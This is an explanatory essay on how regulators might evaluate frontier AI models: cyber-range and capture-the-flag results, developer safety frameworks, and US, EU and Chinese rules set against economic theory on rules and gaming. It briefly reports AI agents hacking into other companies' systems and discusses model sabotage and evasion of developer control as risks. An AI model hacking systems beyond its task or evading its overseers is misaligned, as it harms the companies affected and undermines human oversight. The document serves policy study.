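# Fixed Metrics or Audited Judgment: How Regulators Should Evaluate Frontier AI Models

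## What is the choice between fixed metrics and audited ones?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train them. People use them to write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of the same abilities could do serious harm, since a model that finds security flaws for a software company can also find them for a criminal. To limit such harm, a government needs a way to tell how dangerous a model is. It can set the safety tests and pass marks for every developer, or it can let each developer choose its own tests and have someone outside the company check the choice and the reasoning behind it.

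Definitions of a frontier model differ. Several US state laws use training compute, with a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

### Evaluations and safety frameworks

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or cannot do because its safeguards stop it. Tests of cyberattack ability are a good running example because governments run them and publish the results. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos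 Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second kind of test uses a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. AISI used a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover and would take a human about 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

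Governments want such tests before release because the developer can still fix what the testers find. According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI have found safety problems this way, which developers then fixed. They also give a reason not to leave testing to the companies, which compete on capability and speed while judging whether their own products are too risky to ship. Tests are also useful after release, because developers keep changing a model and the software around it, so a finding can go out of date within weeks, and because defenders need to know what attackers may soon have. When AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, two weeks after the launch, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber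 test in five hours*.

Developers also test their own models, and most large developers explain how in a safety framework, a published document stating which severe risks the company tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve of these frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger protections, such as securing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) against theft and restricting what users can get out of it. Eight include conditions for halting development, and eleven mention cyberattacks or malware among the risks.

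Most of these thresholds are described in words, though xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts the usual practice of verbal thresholds with aviation and nuclear power, where risk managers use explicit numerical limits. Under OpenAI's framework, which is typical, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

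### Five decisions

Whoever designs an evaluation regime has to settle five things:

1. Which risk to look for. Here it is the risk that a model attacks computer networks, on someone's orders or on its own.
2. Which metric to report, such as the share of attempts that end in full takeover of a network.
3. Which test produces the number. This covers the tasks themselves and also the conditions: how many attempts, how much computing, safeguards on or off.
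4. Which pass mark to apply, meaning the value at which a duty or a prohibition begins.
5. Which consequence follows, from a notice to the authority up to a ban on release.

These are separate decisions, and each can change the verdict on a model. Mythos Preview's ten runs on The Last Ones score 30% if the metric is complete takeovers and 69% if it is steps completed.

The choice of test matters at least as much. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% when OpenAI ran it on ExploitBench, a benchmark (a reusable set of test tasks with a scoring method) of how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. AISI and CAISI had used the same benchmark in July on the Chinese model Kimi K3, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, used other suites. It found that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges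 in a suite built on real software and hardware, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. (The higher score on hard than on medium suggests that the difficulty labels are rough.) On a suite of full attack scenarios, Astra averaged 59%. All of these are respectable measures of cyber ability, but the model would exceed a 50% threshold on some of them and fall below it on others.

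Test conditions also affect a model's score. A model's token budget limits how much text it can read and write during an attempt, and AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A developer that stops at 10 million will understate what its model can do, even if it reports its results honestly.

The last decision is what consequence follows when a model crosses a danger line. It need not be a ban, but people tend to assume it is, so this decision is easy to overlook. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model did meet that level. The company released Astra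 two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's framework requires the company to reduce the risk from a Critical model sufficiently, both during development and before release, and OpenAI judged that its new safeguards did so.

### The cyber test under four regimes

An authority can make each of the five decisions itself or leave it to the developer. Many combinations are possible, but four are enough to show the range.

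| Decision | Prescribed test | Prescribed metric | Audited judgment | Disclosure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Authority | Authority | Authority in outline, developer in detail | Developer |
| Metric | Authority | Authority | Developer, subject to audit | Developer |
| Test | Authority | Developer | Developer, subject to audit | Developer |
| Pass mark | Authority | Authority | Developer, subject to audit | Developer, if there is one |
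| Consequence | Authority | Authority | Developer, subject to audit | Developer |

Suppose that in April 2026 an authority had made The Last Ones its official test. Every developer gives its model ten attempts, each with AISI's budget of 100 million tokens. If the model takes over the network three or more times, the developer may not release it generally without a stated set of safeguards. With a prescribed test like this, developers know the requirements in advance, outsiders can compare models, and nobody has to trust anyone's judgment when a model is tested. The rule would have applied to Mythos Preview, which took over the network exactly three times, but it would not have applied if the threshold had been four.

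The trouble is that such a test may not stay useful for long. AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon fail to separate the strongest models. It spent five months with the security firm SpecterOps on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as having expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Public benchmarks have the same problem. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater of the security company Armadin said that its AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

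With a prescribed metric, the authority defines what developers must report but lets them choose how to measure it. For example, each developer must report how often its model, working without help, takes over a company network that would take a human expert 20 hours, and must act if the figure exceeds 30%. Because the developer builds the network, it can keep the tasks out of training data and replace the test when the test becomes too easy for models. It also controls details that raise or lower the figure, such as the token budget and whether the network contains an easy way in.

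Under audited judgment, the developer chooses both the metric and the pass mark, and an outsider decides whether those choices are good enough. OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the developer's role. After the perfect score on ExploitBench, the company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. It also had experts direct the model against a hardened browser and operating system. It then weighed all the results against a threshold defined in words, and no single score determined the outcome. An auditor would ask whether 20 flaws are enough, whether the experts drew out the model's full capabilities, and whether the threshold is in the right place.

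In practice, the process was looser. AISI ran its own test and said that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also describes a pilot, started in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Astra was in one respect an easy case, because the developer itself concluded that its model was dangerous. An auditor is more useful when a developer concludes that its model is safe.

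Under a disclosure-only regime, the developer publishes its framework and results, and readers judge them for themselves. OpenAI's posts about Astra would fully satisfy such a regime, but much less detailed posts might too. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough to tell whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

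### Rules and principles, outcomes and management

Legal theorists have long described part of this choice as one between rules and principles. A rule is a requirement whose content the authority settles before anyone acts, such as a numerical limit. A principle states an aim, and someone must then judge what it requires in each case. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the requirement that frontier systems be "safe and secure" as an example of a principle, and a duty to test models by a set protocol as an example of a rule. Rules offer certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know exactly what behaviour it wants, but they leave developers less certain and give enforcers more work. The two are ends of a spectrum, and each requirement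 can fall at a different point on it. For example, a law might specify exactly what happens when a model fails a cyber test, but set only a principle for the test itself.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. They say this recommendation depends on seven assumptions, one of which is that regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. They accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if this assumption is wrong. The history of other industries offers some evidence on whether it holds.

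People often confuse this distinction with a second one, which is whether a requirement applies to outcomes or to how a firm manages itself. A ceiling on a model's score on a cyber range is a rule about outcomes, and "no model may give serious help to attackers" is a principle about outcomes. A requirement to test for six weeks before each release and have a director sign the report is a rule about management, and "maintain adequate procedures for finding cyber risks" is a principle about management. So a regime can have very strict paperwork requirements without setting any limit on how dangerous a model may be.

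Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should often focus on a developer's procedures and activities, and less narrowly on the properties of its models. Their examples include how a developer handles secret algorithms and watches for sabotage by insiders, which a test of the finished model would not reveal. Fixed metrics measure outcomes, but only indirectly. The regulator is concerned with attacks on real networks, and a score on a simulated network is a proxy for them.

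### Compliance audits and adequacy audits

"Audit" can mean two different checks. A compliance audit establishes whether the developer did what the law or its own framework requires. An adequacy audit judges whether the developer's tests, thresholds and reasoning are good enough to keep the risk down. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, although they prefer "review" for checks that companies undergo voluntarily.

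Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model on ten old, well-known security flaws and to hold back any model that exploits all ten. Its latest model exploits nine, so the developer reports this truthfully and releases the model. A compliance auditor will find nothing wrong, but an adequacy auditor should object to almost everything, since the tasks are stale and the pass mark is absurd. Conversely, a developer that has excellent tests but ran one of them a week late fails on compliance and may well pass on adequacy.

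The two checks also call for different skills and powers. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to check compliance. The reviewer can apply the framework as it stands, turn it into a list of controls and check whether each exists, or turn it into a set of processes and grade how mature each is. All three take the framework's content as given. An adequacy auditor needs an independent view of the risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating the company's selection. The best current practice reaches only the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and the top two are not yet feasible.

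When a framework is vague, auditing whether a developer followed it is hard to separate from auditing whether it is adequate. To check whether OpenAI applied its own Critical threshold correctly, an auditor has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be, which are judgments about substance. If the threshold were numerical, the auditor could look the answer up. Adequacy audits also require somebody to decide what "good enough" means. If auditors settle on a common answer and apply it to every developer, they have created something close to a fixed metric, set by auditors instead of the government.

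So far there is little of either kind. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed by May 2025 to commission compliance reviews, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside checks of compliance were still limited and that there were no standardised external audits. Where developers define their own thresholds, as they do under the California and EU texts that METR excerpts, a legal requirement for "an independent audit", with nothing more specified, might produce only proof that a company kept promises it chose itself.

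Three worries recur in arguments over these regimes: gaming, regulatory capture and unforeseen capabilities. Gaming means improving a reported number without improving the safety it is meant to show. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a version of it wherever a firm can keep its models just below a regulatory threshold. Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public, whether through the officials who write the test or through auditors who depend on developers for their fees. Unforeseen capabilities are dangerous abilities for which nobody has yet set a test or a threshold. Anthropic's framework, as excerpted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to keeping a list of abilities that might be dangerous but whose thresholds it cannot yet define.

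## Which approach do current AI rules take?

Most AI laws specify which companies and disasters they cover but let developers choose the tests and pass marks. They differ mainly in who checks the developer's work. China is the exception, with a national standard that sets the number of test questions and the percentage needed to pass. However, that standard deals mostly with the content of a chatbot's answers and barely covers the dangerous abilities that worry American and European lawmakers.

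### Three American states

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, took effect in January 2026. Two other states then copied much of its wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) phases in over 2027 and 2028.

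All three laws define their scope with numbers. They use the 10^26 threshold for frontier models and count any later fine-tuning towards it. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The three laws also define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or committing a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

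That last condition matters for cyber tests. An attack in which a model takes over a hospital network by itself could meet the definition, but the same attack probably would not if a criminal steered the model through it step by step. A developer could therefore comply without measuring how much its model helps a skilled human attacker.

The developer makes the remaining decisions. It must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it uses outside evaluators. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. None of the three laws specifies a benchmark, a minimum number of attempts or a score, and none bans releasing a model that reaches a given level of ability.

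The states can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the maximum rises to $3 million for later violations, which is about 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in scope. If a new model crosses one of the developer's thresholds, none of the three laws prevents the developer from raising that threshold, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

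SB 53 is based on the view that companies hold much of the technical expertise and governments lack evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an approach in which governments trust companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify the claims. California does little of this verification so far. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, but SB 53 provides for no audit and no government testing. Of the four regimes in the previous section, California's is closest to disclosure only, though it adds a state definition of the risk and fines for dishonesty.

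New York's law is similar but leaves more room for later rules. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks, and lets that office adopt regulations and consider extra reporting requirements. This power probably does not extend to setting tests or pass marks. Lawmakers dropped a third-party audit that had been in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

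### The Illinois audit

Illinois kept the audit requirement. Large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to perform "an independent audit of compliance", starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. The audit is of the company, though, and the auditor does not have to test any model.

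The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few firms will qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack AI expertise, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

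The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published under the law. The developer may impose security conditions, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or limiting notes and copies. The access clause includes nothing about running tests on the model.

The auditor's report must contain:

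- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving the developer's compliance processes
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has named senior people to carry out the work and given them real authority
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the staff involved and any conflicts of interest, with the lead auditor's signature.

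Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that breaks its framework. An unfavourable report carries no penalty in itself, although the attorney general could sue over the violations it describes.

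Judging by the statute, this is a compliance audit plus an assessment of management. The auditor checks that the framework covers ten required topics and that the developer follows it. The report does not have to include an opinion on whether the tests are hard enough or the thresholds are in the right place. The developer in the earlier example, with its ten stale security flaws, could therefore receive a clean report.

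Two provisions move the audit slightly towards judging adequacy. The first requires an assessment of internal controls, which goes beyond a yes-or-no check because it concerns the quality of the developer's management. The second bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban is in the same section of the law as the framework duties, so an audit of compliance with that section has to cover it. An auditor can hardly tell whether "our model poses no serious cyber risk" is misleading without looking at the tests behind the claim. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so weak tests that the company sincerely believed in might still pass.

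Under a separate provision, Illinois will let developers follow designated federal rules instead of its own, provided those rules require independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and incident reporting. Such an audit could cover the quality of the assessment, but this wording describes only the federal rules and does not widen what the Illinois auditor has to report.

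### Who may be an auditor

California does not require audits of frontier developers, but in September 2026 it passed two laws about the people who would carry out such audits. The first, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use.

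Under this approach, the auditor chooses the metric, rather than the authority or the developer. The state considers the proposed metric when deciding whether to designate the auditor. If several organisations qualify with different metrics, a developer could choose the auditor whose metric suits its model.

The effect is limited for now because no developer has to hire one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. An audit can still help a developer that is sued over harm from its model, because the fact that the audit took place under an identified standard is relevant evidence, though not decisive.

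The second law, AB 1405, is compulsory, but it applies to auditors. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. An audit is covered if it examines controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must be independent of the companies they audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it, whereas an earlier version would have barred them from taking one for 12 months after the audit.

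Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), orders a study of whether a framework for independent verification organisations would be feasible and what it would do, but does not license any such organisations. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by a campaign group, expects a licensing bill in early 2027.

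### The White House Accord

The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, President Trump and technology executives signed an accord on safety controls. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and said they would work to keep their tools from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

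Whether a model works as intended is an odd test for dangerous capabilities. It suits an agent that breaks into a system nobody told it to touch. But a model built to find software flaws is working as intended when it finds them very well, however useful it may be to criminals.

The accord had no deadlines until the White House published them on 3 December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

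The word "internal" indicates that each company will write its own standards, and the list includes no step at which a government agency approves them. The list also doesn't specify what the auditor will examine, which criteria will apply, who will read the findings or what happens if they are bad. Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. Until the companies fill these gaps, nobody can say whether the auditors will check compliance, adequacy or something else. The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois accepts only federal laws, regulations or guidance that require an audit at least substantially equivalent to its own.

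### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", to conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Despite the word "standardised", the article sets out a principle, with no protocol, metric or pass mark.

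The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but providers that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply with Article 55, while others must show compliance by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused.

The Safety and Security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. The list is wider than the American definition because it includes manipulation and because cyber offence covers help to human attackers.

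Developers still choose the tests, but the chapter sets conditions on their quality. Evaluations must be scientifically rigorous, and evaluators must try to draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could. A developer that tested a model with only a small token budget would have trouble meeting the second condition. Qualified external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches properly and finds nobody suitable.

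The developer must also set and justify its own criteria for what level of each risk is acceptable. These criteria usually define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer may go ahead with development and release only if it judges the risks acceptable. It then reports its results and reasoning to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

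The code also distinguishes a framework's adequacy from the developer's adherence to it, the same distinction that separates the two kinds of audit. Signatories must review both at least once a year. They do this themselves, so the outside judgment on adequacy has to come from the AI Office.

The Act gives the Commission enforcement powers that apply from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make the EU regime the closest of those described here to audited judgment, but the Act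 does not require the Commission to evaluate every model or to carry out evaluations every year.

### China

China's rules for generative AI are much more numerical. Measures that took effect in August 2023 require services offered to the public and capable of influencing public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a technical document, TC260-003, on what the assessment should contain. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has continued this approach since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but a provider that needs to register has a strong reason to meet it.

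TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for specialised uses such as medical information. The provider must build three banks of test questions: at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, at least 500 that the model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should answer. The provider then tests the model on samples from these banks and compares the results with fixed pass marks.

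| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark in TC260-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, reviewed by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

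A provider could easily reach the 95% refusal rate in the second-to-last row by making its model refuse almost everything, but the model would then fail the test in the last row.

Another weakness is that the provider writes the questions, within the required categories, and may carry out the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. The provider therefore has some freedom to write easy questions, which makes this a prescribed metric and not a fully prescribed test under the earlier classification. The 90% mark is also an average. If one political risk accounts for 50 of the 2,000 questions in the bank, or 2.5%, a model could give unacceptable answers to all 50 and still score 97.5% if it answered the rest acceptably.

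TC260-003 is the clearest fixed-metric regime in AI, but its numbers apply to the risks that are easiest to sample and count, and they measure little about dangerous capabilities. It tells providers to pay attention to longer-term risks, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. However, it sets no question bank or pass mark for any of these. A reviewer can judge whether an answer is discriminatory by reading it, whereas finding out whether a model can take over a well-defended network requires an elaborate experiment.

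### The regimes side by side

| Decision | California, New York, Illinois | White House Accord | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | State | Unintended behaviour, in outline | Four risks in the code; developer adds others | Authority |
| Metric | Developer | Open | Developer, subject to review | Authority |
| Test | Developer | Open | Developer, within quality conditions | Provider writes questions; authority sets number and categories |
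| Pass mark | Developer | Open | Developer, with justification | Authority |
| Consequence | Developer; state fines broken promises | Open | Developer; Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Authority, through registration |
| Outside check | Compliance audit, in Illinois only | Auditor with undefined task | External evaluators and AI Office | Registration authority |

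## When does theory favour a fixed rule, and when a reviewed judgment?

Economic theory favours a fixed rule when the same question comes up often and its answer changes slowly, or when the authority has little capacity to investigate. It favours a reviewed judgment when cases are few or the technology changes quickly, provided the reviewer is competent enough to find errors. Frontier AI does not fit either case well, because tests go out of date quickly but few people can yet review a developer's reasoning. Most of the theory comes from work on courts, workplaces, pollution and banks, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

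### How many cases justify a rule

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule usually costs more to write than a principle, which he calls a "standard", because the authority has to work out the right answer in advance. A principle costs more to apply, because each firm has to work out what it requires, and a judge or auditor then has to do the same. Kaplow adds that firms are more likely to behave as the law intends under a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires before they act.

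Simple arithmetic captures the trade-off. Let F be the cost of writing the requirement and v the cost of applying it to one case, including the cost of wrong decisions. The rule becomes cheaper once the number of cases exceeds

n* = (F_rule − F_std) / (v_std − v_rule)

Suppose, for illustration, that the rule costs 20 to write and 1 per case to apply, while the principle costs 2 to write and 4 per case to apply. Then n* = (20 − 2) / (4 − 1) = 6. At six cases, both cost 26 in total. At ten, the rule costs 30 and the principle 42.

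This assumes the rule stays good once written. If the authority has to rewrite it every year at full cost, five years of rules cost 100 to write, and n* rises from 6 to (100 − 2) / 3, or about 33 cases. That is between six and seven cases a year, instead of six over the whole five years.

Cyber tests may need rewriting even more often, as the short useful life of AISI's Zero Energy range suggests. Suppose five developers each release three models a year, which makes 15 cases. With one rewrite a year, the rule costs 35 a year and the principle costs 60. With a rewrite every three months, the rule costs 95, which makes the principle cheaper.

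The authority could save money by leaving an old rule in place, but the rule would then produce more wrong decisions. If these raise v_rule from 1 to 3, n* triples to 18. If they raise it to 4, no number of cases makes the rule worthwhile. v_std can also fall when auditors publish their reasoning, because later auditors can reuse it. If this halves v_std to 2, n* also becomes 18.

Kaplow separates when an authority settles a requirement from how detailed the requirement is. A cyber rule could set a different pass mark for each token budget, while an auditor could judge every model by one crude question. So if a fixed test is too crude, the remedy may be a more detailed test rather than an audit.

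Schuett and colleagues favour starting with principles partly because they assume that frontier risks are poorly understood and change fast, and that many safety practices are still new. In the formula, both assumptions increase the burden of keeping rules up to date. They also assume that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the regulator wants, which keeps v_std low. If developers can't, or if reviewers make many mistakes, principles have less of an advantage over rules.

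### Goodhart's law

So far we have assumed that the harm from errors does not depend on what developers do, but in practice developers respond to the test. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer and a worker who has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills tested.

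In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. These efforts, listed as t, cost the worker C(t) and are worth B(t) to the employer. The employer sees only measures of performance, x = μ(t) + ε, where ε is random error. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus on each measure, with the bonus rates given by α. The worker therefore chooses the efforts that maximise α·μ(t) − C(t), which does not include B(t).

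The employer sets the bonus rates with this response in mind, and also considers that bonuses based on noisy measures expose the worker to risk. In the key case, the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between tasks, so a higher bonus on one task draws hours away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on tasks that compete with it for attention. Sometimes a fixed wage with no bonus is best, even when some of the work can be measured well.

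An invented example shows how this could happen in AI. A developer has two risks to reduce: cyberattacks, which the official test covers, and sabotage by the model itself, which the test does not cover. The safety gained on each risk is the square root of the months spent on it, so the first months help most. Without regulation, the developer does six months of work to protect its reputation and splits them evenly, for a total safety gain of √3 + √3 ≈ 3.46.

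The authority then bans the release of any model that fails the cyber test. The developer raises its effort to ten months and spends it all on cyber. Cyber safety rises from 1.73 to 3.16, but total safety falls from 3.46 to 3.16 because the developer no longer works on sabotage. An official who saw only the test results would think safety had nearly doubled.

The developer in this example does real work on cyber safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also allows for gaming, since a measure may respond to activities the employer does not want, such as manipulating accounts. They mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to statewide tests. Training an AI model on a benchmark's answers would be equivalent, and companies competing on public leaderboards face a similar temptation.

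The authority can weaken the effect by measuring more risks or by attaching a milder consequence to the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest, with strong incentives only for the first. A developer could likewise give its sabotage researchers their own staff and budget, which managers could not move to the cyber test when a deadline approached.

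Audits have a similar problem. If release depends on an auditor's opinion, the developer has a reason to work on whatever impresses auditors, such as long documents that look thorough. But an auditor can object on seeing that nobody is working on sabotage risks, which a cyber score wouldn't show.

### When enforcement is weak

Economists usually prefer taxing a harmful activity to banning or capping it, because a tax lets the activity continue where it is worth more than the harm. Governments often use bans and caps anyway. In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue that this is because they can be cheaper to enforce. In one of their examples, a shop can avoid an extra tax on Sunday alcohol sales by recording them as Saturday sales, and an inspector has to go through its books to find out. If the law bans Sunday sales, the inspector only has to drive past, and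 any passer-by can complain.

In their model, an enforcer gains A from proving a violation, and proving it costs c. Finding an unpaid tax costs another K, whereas finding a breach of the ban costs nothing. The enforcer will therefore pursue tax evaders only if A is greater than K + c, but will enforce the ban whenever A is greater than c, so only the ban works when A is between c and K + c.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A is 5, c is 3 and K is 4. Half the firms gain 10 from the activity and half gain 2, and each firm that operates causes harm of 7.

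- With no enforcement, every firm operates and society loses 1 per firm on average.
- An enforced ban stops every firm, for a result of 0.
- An enforced tax of 7 would drive out only the firms that gain 2, for a result of +1.5.

In theory, the tax is the best policy, but enforcing it requires A to be above 7. When A is 5, nobody checks, and the result is the same as with no policy. The crude ban does better in that case, though even the ban would fail if A fell below 3.

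Glaeser and Shleifer extend the argument to clear rules in general, which also make it easier for superiors to see whether an enforcer is doing the job. They accept that crude rules encourage evasion. For example, when Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, the banks borrowed anyway through elaborate swap contracts.

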